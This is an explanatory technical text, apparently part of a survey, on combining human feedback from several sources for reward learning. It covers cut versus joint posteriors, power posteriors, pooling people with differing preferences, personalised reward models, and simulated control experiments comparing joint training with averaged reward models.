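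*Semi-Modular Inference* (Carmona and Nicholls, 2020) introduces a parameter η that interpolates between the cut and the joint posterior. The method first estimates the shared unknown with the doubtful source's likelihood raised to the power η, then re-estimates that source's own unknowns with its likelihood at full strength. Setting η to 0 gives the cut, and setting it to 1 gives the joint posterior. According to *Bayesian Modular Inference for Copula Models with Potentially Misspecified Marginals* (2026), the original motivation was that the joint posterior can be better than the cut when the misspecification is only moderate.

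### Down-weighting a likelihood

A simpler method raises each source's likelihood to its own power:

p(r) · p(D₁ | r)^η₁ · … · p(D_M | r)^η_M

Suppose a designer pools the readings from the example by Jacob and colleagues without any term for bias. The estimate is 0.95 if the doubtful source has full weight. Giving that source a power of 0.01 makes its thousand readings count as ten and lowers the estimate to 0.15. A fixed power slows the growth of the error as readings accumulate but doesn't limit it, so the estimate returns to 0.95 if the source grows to 100,000 readings.

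Giving every source the same power helps even less. With reports of 0 and 10, a power of 0.01 for both increases the standard deviation from 0.07 to 0.7 but leaves the mean at 5. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, prove a related result for a single power applied to all the data. With moderate to large samples, changing the power hardly affects predictions, and it doesn't fix the miscalibration that a wrong model causes.

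The designer also has to choose the powers. Fitting them along with the reward doesn't work, because the probability of any set of choices is at most 1, so raising it to a smaller power makes it larger, and the fit would favour ignoring the data. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, estimate the powers from held-out data instead. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, prove some guarantees for powers chosen from the data, but describe practical advice on choosing the power as still an open question.

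Held-out data can't show which source to trust. In the example with the biased readings, ignoring the doubtful data gave the best predictions of the trusted data, and vice versa. A designer who tunes the powers on all the feedback could favour whichever source is largest.

### Putting the error into the model

Supporters of joint inference can reply that all these failures come from bad joint models, and that a better model would allow for the possible error. This is true in the example by Jacob and colleagues. If the prior for the bias had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.1, the joint estimate would be 0.07, almost the same as the cut estimate. The 1,000 doubtful readings would then add hardly any information, as they should when their bias is unknown.

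If one source reports 0 and another reports 10, a joint model doesn't have to estimate 5. *Bayesian Heavy-tailed Models and Conflict Resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews models that replace the normal distribution with one that allows occasional large errors. If both sources have Cauchy errors (a standard heavy-tailed choice) with a scale of 0.1, the posterior has equal peaks near 0 and 10, and its density at 5 is about 1/600 of its density at the peaks. The proofs reviewed in the paper show that such models reject some of the conflicting sources as the conflict grows. O'Hagan and Pericchi add that these proofs are far from covering models as complex as those in everyday use.

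The joint model can also include the chance that a source is wrong. Suppose each report has a 90% chance of being reliable, and otherwise has a standard deviation of 10. With reports of 0 and 10, each has about a 48% chance of being the only reliable one. If a third source reports 0.1, the chance that the report of 10 is reliable falls to about 0.1%, while an equal mixture of the three would still give that report a third of the probability. The joint model's result depends on the agreement between the other two sources, so it would be badly overconfident if they agreed because they shared a bias.

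Astronomers have used both ideas on conflicting measurements of the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe expands. *Understanding Data Better with Bayesian and Global Statistical Methods* allowed for the chance that each of 13 measurements was wrong, and found that most had about a 75% chance of being right. *Bayesian `Hyper-Parameters' Approach to Joint Estimation* learned a weight for each dataset, which falls when the data miss the fit by more than their stated errors. The standard method had given one wide range, but the learned weights revealed two separate values, near 50 and 70. A joint analysis can therefore show that its sources conflict.

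In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) use comparisons to learn a shared reward and a β for each expert, which can be negative, as in the crowdworker model of Shejole and colleagues. Changing the sign of the reward and of every β leaves all the predicted choices the same, so the data can't show whether the majority is honest. When the reward started at zero, the method learned the right reward in all 200 simulations with three reliable experts and one "reversed" expert, who always favoured the worse run. With one reliable expert and three reversed ones, also starting from zero, it learned the reversed reward every time. With a reliable majority, small random starting rewards also worked at least 92% of the time, but from a large random start the method was right in only 36% of simulations with three reliable experts and one reversed one.

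Learning a source's reliability also requires knowing which judgements came from that source. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates the reliability of people who annotate language-model answers, but one of its two datasets does not identify its annotators, so it uses the position of each annotation as a rough substitute.

A more flexible model of human error can fit more kinds of mistake, but it gives the designer more ways to explain the same behaviour. If Alice eats cake, she may prefer cake, or she may prefer toast and be bad at getting it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that favouring simple explanations isn't enough to separate people's preferences from their irrationality. The designer has to add an assumption, for example that Alice means what she says on a questionnaire, and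 that assumption can be wrong too.

Some of the damage is unavoidable with any method. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study a learner that receives one comparison from each of M sources in each of K rounds. They let ω limit how far each source's choice probabilities stray from the ideal ones, added up over all the rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their algorithm loses at most

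√(K/M) + ω

in total compared with the best policy. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a loss below the larger of the two terms. Ignoring the imperfection and pooling all the labels equally can cost as much as ω√K, up to a limit of K.

With 10,000 rounds, 4 sources and ω = 30, the algorithm's bound is 80, while equal pooling could lose 3,000. Using 100 sources reduces the bound to 40, but no number of sources can bring it below 30. If the sources' probabilities are off by 5 percentage points in every round, ω is 500, and adding sources hardly helps. Fitting the sources separately doesn't avoid this limit, because it applies to any method that learns from the same labels.

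## When the sources are people who want different things

A misspecified likelihood distorts the estimate of a single underlying reward, but when feedback comes from many people, there may be no such reward. In that case, pooling the data and averaging separate models estimate different quantities, and their results will differ even with unlimited data.

### Sixty per cent against forty

Suppose the cup robot's manufacturer wants one factory setting for all its customers. It asks them to compare route A, which goes round the rug, with route B, which crosses the rug. Sixty percent of customers favour A with log-odds of 2, so they pick A 88% of the time. The other 40% favour B with log-odds of 4, so they pick A 2% of the time.

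If the manufacturer fits a reward to each group with β = 1 and averages the two by group size, the difference between A and B is

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4

so B is better by 0.4. If it fits one Bradley–Terry model to all the choices, the share of choices that went to A is

0.6 × 88% + 0.4 × 2% ≈ 54%

so A is better, by about 0.14.

The average depends on how strong the preferences are, while the pooled model depends on how often people choose each route. These differ because choice probabilities level off as preferences get stronger. Raising the log-odds from 2 to 4 raises the chance of picking the favourite only from 88% to 98%. If the minority's log-odds were 40, the average would favour B by 14.8 in log-odds, but the pooled model would still favour A, at 53%.

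Anonymous choices can't even show that there are two groups, because a population in which everyone favours A with log-odds of 0.14 would also pick A 54% of the time. To compute the average, the manufacturer has to know which answers came from the same person or group.

### Whether log-odds measure how much people care

The average makes sense only if log-odds measure strength of preference. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) makes the usual assumption that each annotator has a reward function and chooses less consistently when two options have similar rewards. Under that assumption, log-odds equal the reward difference multiplied by β, which measures how consistently the annotator chooses for a given difference. The minority's log-odds of 4 could come from a reward difference of 4 with β = 1, or a difference of 2 with β = 2. In the second case, the minority cares no more than the majority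 but answers more consistently, and the average reward difference would be 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 in favour of A.

A joint fit can estimate annotators' relative noise from the comparisons they have in common, but only if they share a reward.

Response times might help separate how strongly people prefer an option from how cautiously they choose. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard psychological model in which evidence drifts at a speed v, with random noise, until it reaches a threshold b for one option or −b for the other. The speed is the difference in utility between the options, and the log-odds of choosing the first are 2bv. A person with b = 1 and v = 2 has log-odds of 4, and so does a more cautious person with b = 2 and v = 1, but the first person takes 0.48 units of time on average and the second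 takes 1.93.

Echenique and colleagues prove that choices and response times together can recover the population's average utility difference, even if each anonymous person answers only once. On simulated data and on a dataset of choices between sooner and later rewards, their estimator matched one that was given the threshold, while estimates from choices alone stayed biased. The objection about careful minorities is that thresholds may differ between people. The paper proposes adjustments for that case, but its main proofs assume that everyone has the same threshold.

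### Pooling ranks options by Borda count

With more than two options, a pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks them by Borda count, an old voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of winning against the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for data with "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is answering. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, a reward function that can take any value for each option, and a small penalty on large rewards so that a best fit always exists.

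The argument is short:

1. At the best fit, changing any one option's reward slightly does not improve the objective. This means that the option's observed average win rate equals the win rate the model predicts for it, plus a small multiple of its reward that comes from the penalty.
2. Both of those terms increase with the option's fitted reward.
3. An option therefore has a higher fitted reward than another exactly when it has a higher observed win rate.

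Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose the survey also includes a route C through the bedroom. Suppose too that 60% of customers rank the routes A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes mistakes. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% against A and all of them against C, for an average of 70%. The pooled model therefore puts B first, although 60% of customers prefer A to B. If the manufacturer had left C out of the survey, A would have come first.

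The majority could also move A into first place by lying. If those customers claimed to rank C above B, B's average would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, leaving A first with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators have this incentive to lie whenever their feedback trains a pooled model.

The pooled ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's deviations from the average utility are independent between options and follow the same distribution for every option, and a mild technical condition holds. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

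By this theory, a pooled model should at least give similar scores to two options that divide people evenly. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that real reward models often scored the two answers about as far apart when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even if the models were trained on every annotator's label.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose fitting a distribution of utilities to each option instead of one number. They tested this on data in which annotators judged some answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. In one version of the method, the options explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were pooled. This drop revealed the conflict without labels for which goal applied. In another version, scoring each answer by the bottom of its distribution reduced how often the model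 preferred the harmful answer on trick prompts from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

### Adding utilities or counting wins

The best-known argument for adding utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It makes two main assumptions about choices between lotteries. The first is that each person, and whoever chooses for the group, maximises expected utility. The second is that if everyone in the group is indifferent between two lotteries, the group's chooser is too.

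The first assumption means that the group's utility for an even chance of two outcomes is halfway between its utilities for those outcomes. The second means that the group's utility depends only on the individual utilities. Together, they imply that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. Each person's utility has an arbitrary unit, so giving everyone equal weight requires a further argument that the units are comparable. The utilities also come from choices between lotteries, while Bradley–Terry rewards come from how consistently people choose between definite options. A designer who averages fitted rewards has to assume that these two measures agree. Some critics reject expected utility for groups. If Ann and Ben would benefit equally from a prize, giving it to Ann and tossing a coin for it give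 the same expected sum of utilities, though the coin toss seems fairer.

Borda count doesn't require comparing how strongly different people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it replaces each person's utility for an option with that option's percentile among all the options for that person, then averages the percentiles across people. A person therefore can't gain influence by caring more or answering more consistently. This protects the group from a few people with extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues say that catering to such people could be dangerous.

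But Borda count can also leave serious needs unmet. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. If 80% of users lose 1 unit from reading about the grants and 20% gain 10, the average gain is 1.2 units. A pooled model would still learn to leave the grants out, because 80% of the comparisons go against them.

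A manufacturer that ships every robot with the same factory setting has to choose a rule of this kind. It doesn't need one if each robot can adapt to its own home and learn what the customer wants from a small amount of feedback.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling, the compromise that worked well for house prices in different cities, can also combine what one person or group wants with what people want on average. For a group with n observations, the estimate is

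w × (group's own mean) + (1 − w) × (common mean), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ² is the variance of the true values between groups and σ² is the noise variance of one observation. If σ² is 1 and τ² is 0.25, the mean of a group with four observations has an error variance of 0.25, so w is 0.5. With one observation w would be 0.2, and with 36 it would be 0.9.

With four observations, the group's own mean and the common mean each have an expected squared error of 0.25, if there are enough groups to determine the common mean precisely. The partially pooled estimate has an expected squared error of 0.125, averaged over groups. But for a group whose true value is more than 0.87 from the common mean, the group's own mean has a lower expected squared error than the partially pooled estimate. If the true values follow a normal distribution, this applies to about 8% of groups.

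*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applied the formula to PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries rated answers from language models on a scale of 0 to 100. Raj first trained one reward model on everyone's comparisons, then fitted a straight line for each of 1,394 people to convert the model's scores into that person's ratings. The typical error on held-out ratings was 25.52 points with one line for everyone, 23.73 with separate lines and 23.33 with partially pooled lines.

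The separate lines needed about 20 ratings per person to match the common line, while the partially pooled lines did better than it with 5 or more. With about 3 ratings, partial pooling did worse than the common line, perhaps because Raj estimated the variances in the formula from the data.

Most of the improvement came from the lines' offsets, which describe how generously each person rates, so the adjustment hardly affects what people seem to want. A rising line can't change which of two answers has the higher score, so the share of pairs ranked correctly stayed at 68.34%. Predicting choices better requires a reward that varies between people.

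### Rewards that depend on the person

*Variational preference learning*, a method from Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, describes each person by a short list of numbers, z. One network, the encoder, reads a few of the person's comparisons and produces a probability distribution q over z. A second network computes the reward from the option and z. Everyone shares both networks, and training maximises

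(average log-probability of the person's choices, given z) − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

where p is a prior that is the same for everyone. The KL term has a similar effect to the common mean in partial pooling, because it keeps q close to the prior unless the person's comparisons justify moving it.

Poddar and colleagues found that rewards for different values of z came out on very different scales, which made it harder to train one policy for everyone. They replaced each reward with the average probability that the person would prefer that option to the others, which is the person's own Borda count. A designer who averaged these rescaled rewards over all users would get the pooled model's ranking again, not a sum of utilities.

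Other methods build each person's reward from shared parts. PAL describes a person as a mixture of a few typical preference profiles. *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models* (Kim, 2026) discusses MiCRo, which trains several reward heads for hidden subgroups and adjusts their weights to the user's context.

Low-rank methods use a weighted sum of J shared reward functions:

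r_i = λ_i1 · φ_1 + … + λ_iJ · φ_J

Only the weights λ are specific to person i. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) has the same structure, with many shared parameters and a few weights per person. The number of shared functions, J, can be small. In a comparison of current methods, *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) used 16 for PReF and 8 for LoRe, both low-rank methods.

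*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduced PReF, which learns the shared functions from many people's comparisons. For a new user, it keeps those functions fixed and fits only the weights, by ordinary logistic regression. After each answer, it shows the user the pair of responses whose comparison is most uncertain under the current weights. A penalty keeps the weights from growing too large by pulling them towards zero rather than towards the average user's weights. With very little data, PReF therefore predicts that the user is nearly indifferent, while partial pooling would predict that the user is typical.

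Meta Reward Modeling, from *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026), is closer to partial pooling in this respect. It learns shared starting weights that need only a small adjustment to suit each person well. A new user's weights start at these values and move only as far as one or a few training steps take them.

### Accuracy and data per person

Personalised methods look best when experimenters build disagreement into the data. Poddar and colleagues simulated one kind of user who judged answers by helpfulness and another by honesty, and removed the pairs on which both agreed. The pooled model was right 49.84% of the time and variational preference learning 74.75%. With four kinds of user, who sometimes agreed, the figures were 53.48% and 61.49%.

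Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to play users with different tastes. Their method, PReF, beat the pooled model after five answers from a new user. It needed up to 30 times fewer answers from the user than standard reward learning to reach the same performance.

The gains are much smaller with real people. Cai and colleagues compared several methods on PRISM, with about three training conversations per person, and on 40 annotators' judgements of Reddit summaries. The table shows the percentage of held-out choices that each method predicted correctly for people in its training data.

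| Method | PRISM, about 3 conversations | Reddit, 100 comparisons | Reddit, 150 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled model | 64.3 | 67.8 | 68.1 |
| Variational preference learning | 64.6 | 67.6 | 67.7 |
| Mixture of profiles (PAL) | 61.7 | 65.8 | 66.3 |
| Low-rank (LoRe) | 63.0 | 68.1 | 68.5 |
| Low-rank with a learned start (Meta Reward Modeling) | 64.8 | 68.7 | 69.0 |

The results varied by about half a point to a point between random splits of the data, so most of these differences are small. Meta Reward Modeling reached 65.3% on PRISM with features from a newer model, but the other methods did not have those features. Removing the learned starting point and training each person's weights independently is a more direct test of partial pooling. When Cai and colleagues did this, accuracy on PRISM fell from 64.8% to 63.1%, below the pooled model's accuracy.

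With far more data per person, fully separate models become competitive. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three large datasets with five to eight users each. Separate models did well, but a shared model with a learned vector for each user beat them by up to 6%. That model also pools partially, because its training objective mixes a term for the specific user with one for a generic user.

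The benefit depended on how much the users disagreed. When simulated users had opposite tastes, both approaches did much better than the pooled model. For the five busiest Reddit annotators, nearly all the methods did about equally well. Those annotators agreed with the majority on 81% to 87% of pairs, which left little to personalise.

Dong and colleagues also tested simulated new users with 30 to 300 comparisons each. A method trained to learn from small samples performed nearly as well as separate models trained on each user's full data. Using the model of the most similar existing user was hardly better than using the pooled model. Fine-tuning a general reward model on one user's preferences reduced its scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%.

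In experiments that kept each person's data private, Kim found that a single model shared by everyone was a better starting point for personal fine-tuning than a model of the person's own group. One test had 40 simulated people in four groups with conflicting tastes and 1,200 training comparisons each. Before any personal fine-tuning, the shared model was right only about half the time, and models of the four true groups did better. After a little fine-tuning on each person's data, the shared model was more accurate. It also gave the best results for 34 real Reddit annotators. These experiments used a language model with only half a billion parameters, so a larger one could behave differently.

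In practice, designers may not know which groups are relevant. Raj checked whether six traits, including age, region and politics, explained how people used the PRISM rating scale. Only gender had a clear effect, and it accounted for less than 2% of the variation in people's offsets.

Any kind of pooling can hurt people with unusual preferences the most. One simulated user in Dong and colleagues' study agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. The pooled model failed to learn this user's preferences, a separate model learned them well, and the shared model with user vectors learned them only partly. In Raj's experiment, partial pooling helped 71.9% of people and hurt 28.1%. It pulls the estimates for people with few ratings most strongly towards the average, so Raj recommends checking its effect on minorities, who may also have the least data.

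## Experiments with simulated control tasks

When people want different things, an experimenter has no single true reward to check a learned one against. Simulations avoid this problem by generating comparisons, demonstrations or ratings from a known reward. The experimenter fits a reward model to this feedback, trains a policy on the learned reward, and measures how much true reward the policy earns. Metz and colleagues used this design to test an average of separately trained reward models. Baur and colleagues, a team that shares three members with the first, used it to compare such an average with joint training.

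### Earlier systems with demonstrations and comparisons

Most earlier systems combined only two kinds of feedback. In 2018, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues used demonstrations and comparisons to learn rewards for Atari video games, but later papers disagree about how the system worked. Metz and colleagues say it used the two in separate phases. Baur and colleagues list it in their introduction among systems that merge separately trained reward models, but their review of related work says the demonstrations gave the system a starting point, which the comparisons then refined. None of these accounts describes a single reward learned with a likelihood for each kind of feedback.

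Training in separate phases can still amount to joint training, depending on what the first phase passes on. In Bıyık and colleagues' work with a robot arm, the first phase passed on a full posterior, so the inference was joint. A system that passes on only a trained policy or a single best-fitting reward loses information about the uncertainty in the first phase's results.

In 2022, Mehta and Losey trained a single reward model on demonstrations, corrections and comparisons from people who physically guided a robot, treating all three as reward-rational choices. According to Baur and colleagues, the system added up a separate loss for each type of feedback, and design choices such as sampling rates determined how much each loss counted. For example, sampling corrections twice as often as the data would justify has about the same effect as squaring their likelihood.

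### An average of six reward models

Metz and colleagues simulated six types of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections (improved versions of given runs), descriptions, and comparisons between descriptions. They used ten environments, made up of six locomotion tasks, one task with a robot arm and three driving tasks. To simulate descriptions, they sorted the recorded situations and actions into 10,000 clusters and labelled each cluster with its average true reward. The other types used 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps.

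Each type of feedback had its own reward model. The two types based on descriptions generally led to the best behaviour, although demonstrations did better in a swimming task. The advantage of descriptions may not carry over to real people, because a simulated description gives the model the reward almost directly. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback would be hard to collect in practice.

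They then merged the six finished models in two ways, with a plain average and with an average weighted by uncertainty. They measured each model's uncertainty by how much the predictions varied within a small ensemble for that type.

In HalfCheetah, where a two-legged robot learns to run, combining feedback types worked as well as the best single type and much better than the average single type. In Walker2d, where a two-legged figure learns to walk, the combination did no better than that average and sometimes worse. Metz and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty estimates may have been poorly calibrated. In preliminary tests, they found that combining selected types worked better than combining all six.

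The ratings and descriptions came from the true reward, while the demonstrations and corrections came from trained expert policies that may not have been optimal, so the models did not all learn from the same standard of behaviour. When Metz and colleagues added noise to the feedback, the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward than those learned from descriptions, and a plain average can't adjust for this difference.

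The experiment also favoured averaging because all six feedback types covered roughly the same recorded behaviour, so no model had to extrapolate to large areas covered only by the others' training data. The average still did poorly in Walker2d. Metz and colleagues did not train a joint model on the same feedback, so we can't tell from their results whether the averaging or the feedback itself caused the poor performance.

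### One reward and four likelihoods

MAVRL, the method of Baur and colleagues, fits a single reward to comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops. A neural network called the encoder takes a situation s and an action a, and returns a normal distribution over the reward, with mean μ and variance σ². A second network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in situation s and acting well afterwards. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

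(sum over feedback types of the average of log p(feedback | R, Q)) − λ_KL · KL(q(R) ‖ p(R)) + λ_TD · (average of log N(Q(s, a) − γ · Q(s′, a′); μ, σ²))

The first term measures how well the rewards explain the feedback. The algorithm draws rewards from the encoder's distributions and calculates the probability of each piece of feedback under them. For comparisons and ratings, this probability depends on the total reward of a run. For demonstrations, it depends on Q, because demonstrators are modeled as picking each action with probability proportional to exp(β · Q(s, a)).

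Stops depend on Q too. At each step, the method calculates how much worse the robot's action was than the best one available. It adds these shortfalls up, discounting older ones by a factor ρ per step, and sets the chance of a stop to

1 − exp(−λ · accumulated shortfall)

Suppose the cup robot makes two moves, each 1 point worse than the best move, with λ and ρ both 0.5. The accumulated shortfall is 1 after the first move and 1.5 after the second, so the chance that the owner presses the switch rises from 39% to 53%.

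The second term keeps the encoder's distribution q close to the prior p, as in variational preference learning. Here the prior for each reward is a standard normal distribution. If the encoder gives a reward a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.25, the divergence is about 2.3.

The third term trains the two networks to agree. If Q is 5 before and after a step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the implied reward for that step is 5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.5. The term is large when the encoder assigns that reward a high probability. If the encoder's distribution had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the implied reward would be three standard deviations from the mean, and training would move the networks closer to agreement.

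The assumed noise in each likelihood only partly determines how much each type of feedback counts in this objective, although Baur and colleagues say that it makes manual balancing unnecessary. Demonstrations and stops affect the encoder only through Q, so λ_TD controls how strongly they influence the reward, and the experimenters tuned λ_TD separately for each task and mix of feedback. As written, the objective also averages the log-likelihoods within each type, whereas Bayes' rule would add them. With 64 comparisons and 256 stops, each stop then counts a quarter as much as each comparison. MAVRL is therefore joint training, but its result only approximates the posterior.

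### Joint training against a plain average

Baur and colleagues tested the method in three grid worlds, one with a sparse reward, one with a cliff and one with traps. They scored each policy by its true reward, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is roughly the best achievable. The table gives averages over ten runs for each type alone, for the post-hoc average and for the joint fit.

| Feedback | Sparse reward | Cliff | Traps |
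|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons alone | 80.0 | 59.2 | 78.3 |
| Demonstrations alone | 95.0 | 80.4 | 46.5 |
| Ratings alone | 58.8 | 41.1 | 60.4 |
| Stops alone | 90.0 | 84.1 | 46.1 |
| All four, models averaged | 94.1 | 54.9 | 47.3 |
| All four, trained jointly | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.3 |

In LunarLander, where the policy has to land a spacecraft, the joint fit scored 93.5 and the average 59.9.

The averaged model lost much of what the separate models had learned. In the cliff world, it scored lower than three of the four models it combined. Picking one of the four at random would have given an expected score of 66.2 there and 57.8 in the trap world, both higher than the averaged model's scores. As in the example of Alice's flights, an average of rewards can favour behaviour that none of the original rewards ranks first.

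The joint fit had a large advantage because the simulator generated feedback from the same formulas that MAVRL assumes. Comparisons came from a Bradley–Terry model, demonstrations from the noisy-choice model, ratings from noisy perceptions sorted into bands, and stops from the accumulated shortfall. The experiment therefore shows what joint training can gain when the designer knows how the feedback arises.

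Plain averaging was also a weak way to combine the separately trained models. Suppose the demonstration model gives a grid square a reward of 0.8 with variance 0.2, while the other three models have no evidence about that square and return the prior's mean of 0 and variance of 1. The plain average is 0.2. Weighting each mean by its precision (the inverse of its variance) and counting the prior only once gives 0.8, and the encoder already supplies the means and variances this needs. Dividing every reward by four would do no harm, but the plain average shrinks only the rewards of squares that few models have evidence about, which changes their value relative to the other squares.

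Baur and colleagues did not test this stronger merger. It might have narrowed the gap, but it would still have lacked the covariances between squares. Those matter here because comparisons and ratings constrain the total reward of a run, so a higher reward in one square implies lower rewards in others. The gap in the table therefore measures the loss from plain averaging and is weak evidence of how much a careful merger would lose.

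A careful merger of separate models would also need reliable variances. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that AVRIL, the demonstration-only method on which MAVRL builds, makes the reward's variance much too small because it learns a single estimate of Q and ties the reward to it. In one test, the true rewards of both the goal and an obstacle were extremely unlikely under AVRIL's posterior. MAVRL also uses a single estimate of Q, so its variances may be too small as well. If they are, using them to weight separate models would give too much influence to inaccurate models with small variances.

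### The same amount of feedback for every mix

In the table, the joint fit and the average both used all four sets of feedback, while each single-type model used only one. Some of the joint fit's advantage over the single-type models could come from having more data. Baur and colleagues therefore ran another test in which every mix had the same total number of items, 256 for LunarLander and 64 for everything else. For each mix, an automatic search chose how to divide the items between types.

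| Task | Best single type | Best pair | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | 70.0 (comparisons) | 88.2 (demonstrations and ratings) | 52.9 |
| Cliff | 61.6 (ratings) | 99.1 (demonstrations and ratings) | 61.9 |
| Traps | 74.5 (comparisons) | 75.5 (comparisons and ratings) | 46.3 |
| LunarLander | 115.7 (demonstrations) | 101.4 (demonstrations and ratings) | 112.4 |

Scores above 100 are possible because the policy used as the standard was not perfect. In two easier tasks, balancing a pole and swinging up a double pendulum, every mix scored at least 97.5.

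With so little feedback, using all four types was a poor choice in the grid worlds. It scored an average of 53.7 over the three grids, compared with 67.8 for comparisons alone and 80.9 for demonstrations with ratings. Demonstrations with ratings was the best of the six pairs, but it was not reliable either, scoring only 55.5 in the trap world. Picking the best pair after seeing the results also makes it look somewhat better than it is, and many of these scores have standard errors of 10 points or more. Still, its lead in the cliff world is probably too large to be due to luck.

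The pairs were also trained jointly, so this result isn't evidence against joint training itself. It shows that adding a source hurts performance when it replaces more useful feedback. Yet the search for the best mix of all four types could have come close to the winning pair by giving comparisons and stops tiny shares. Either the search missed such mixes, or even a few items of the wrong type hurt performance noticeably. Each search tried between 125 and 200 settings, and the four-type search had the most possible mixes to cover.

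The search also scored each setting by the true reward that the resulting policy earned. A designer learning from people can't do this, because the true reward is unknown. Judging settings by how well they predict further feedback would not always lead to the same choice. In the trap world, the reward learned from all four types was closer to the true one than that of any other mix, at a distance of 0.478, and the resulting policy scored 46.3. The reward learned from comparisons and ratings was farther away, at 0.633, but its policy scored 75.5.

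Another version of the paper reports lower scores for all four types together, even without the limit on total feedback: 70.0 for the sparse reward, 90.8 for the cliff, 83.1 for the traps and 80.4 for LunarLander. There, demonstrations alone scored 62.6 in the cliff world and comparisons alone 20.4, but a joint fit to both scored only 16.3. Baur and colleagues suggest that the two types may have pulled the networks in conflicting directions during training. If the likelihoods were correct, extra evidence would not make an exact posterior worse on average, so a drop this large probably comes from the approximation or the training. The same problem could occur in larger joint models.

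In the notes to their code, Baur and colleagues warn that retraining a model with the same settings on different hardware can noticeably change the result of an individual run, but they expect averages over runs to be stable.

### Moving a learned reward to a new environment

A policy that earns a high score may have learned from a reward that is wrong in places the policy never visits. To look for such errors, Baur and colleagues kept each learned reward fixed, changed the environment and trained a new policy. They made the robot's actions in the grids partly random, changed the relative lengths of the double pendulum's two parts, and gave the spacecraft stronger gravity and wind.

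Performance fell more slowly with rewards learned from all four types of feedback than with rewards learned from a single type. Both generally held up better than copying the demonstrator's actions, which gives a policy no reward from which to work out new behaviour. This supports using several types of feedback, but the test didn't include the average of separately trained models, so it can't show whether joint training produces rewards that transfer better than averaged ones.

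### Feedback noisier than the model assumes

Baur and colleagues also tested MAVRL with wrong likelihoods. They made the simulated person much less consistent than MAVRL assumed. For comparisons, the true β was 0.01 and the assumed β was 5, so when two options differed in reward by 1, the person chose the better one 50.2% of the time instead of the assumed 99.3%. For demonstrations, the true β was 0.1 and the assumed β was 10, so MAVRL treated almost random wandering as nearly perfect behaviour. They also added unmodelled noise to the ratings and made the person much slower to press the stop switch than MAVRL assumed.

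| Corrupted feedback in the joint fit | Sparse reward | Cliff | Traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.3 |
| Comparisons | 90.0 | 90.3 | 91.9 |
| Demonstrations | 50.0 | 38.1 | 73.0 |
| Ratings | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Stops | 90.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| All four | 50.0 | 43.2 | 53.8 |

Corrupting the demonstrations did by far the most harm. Standard errors were as high as 17 points, so the smaller differences in the table mean little, but the drops of 50 and 62 points from corrupted demonstrations are clear. In the sparse and cliff worlds, corrupting the demonstrations alone did about as much damage as corrupting everything.

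One likely reason is that, over many comparisons, random mistakes in favour of one run partly offset those in favour of another. But the model treats a wandering demonstration as evidence that every step was close to the best one available. With β assumed to be 10, this evidence was too strong for the three other types to outweigh.

With bad demonstrations included, the joint fit also did worse in all three worlds than uncorrupted comparisons alone, which had scored 80.0, 59.2 and 78.3, even though the fit included those comparisons along with good ratings and good stops. A designer who kept separate models and knew which one to distrust could have avoided this loss. A wrong likelihood for one source can damage a shared reward in this way, although this happened for only one of the four sources.

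Averaging may not have been safer. The corruption test covered single types and the joint fit, but not the post-hoc average. The model trained on bad demonstrations scored 9.9, 15.0 and 43.0 on its own, and a plain average would still have given it a quarter of the weight. Even without corruption, the average scored only 54.9 in the cliff world and 47.3 in the trap world.

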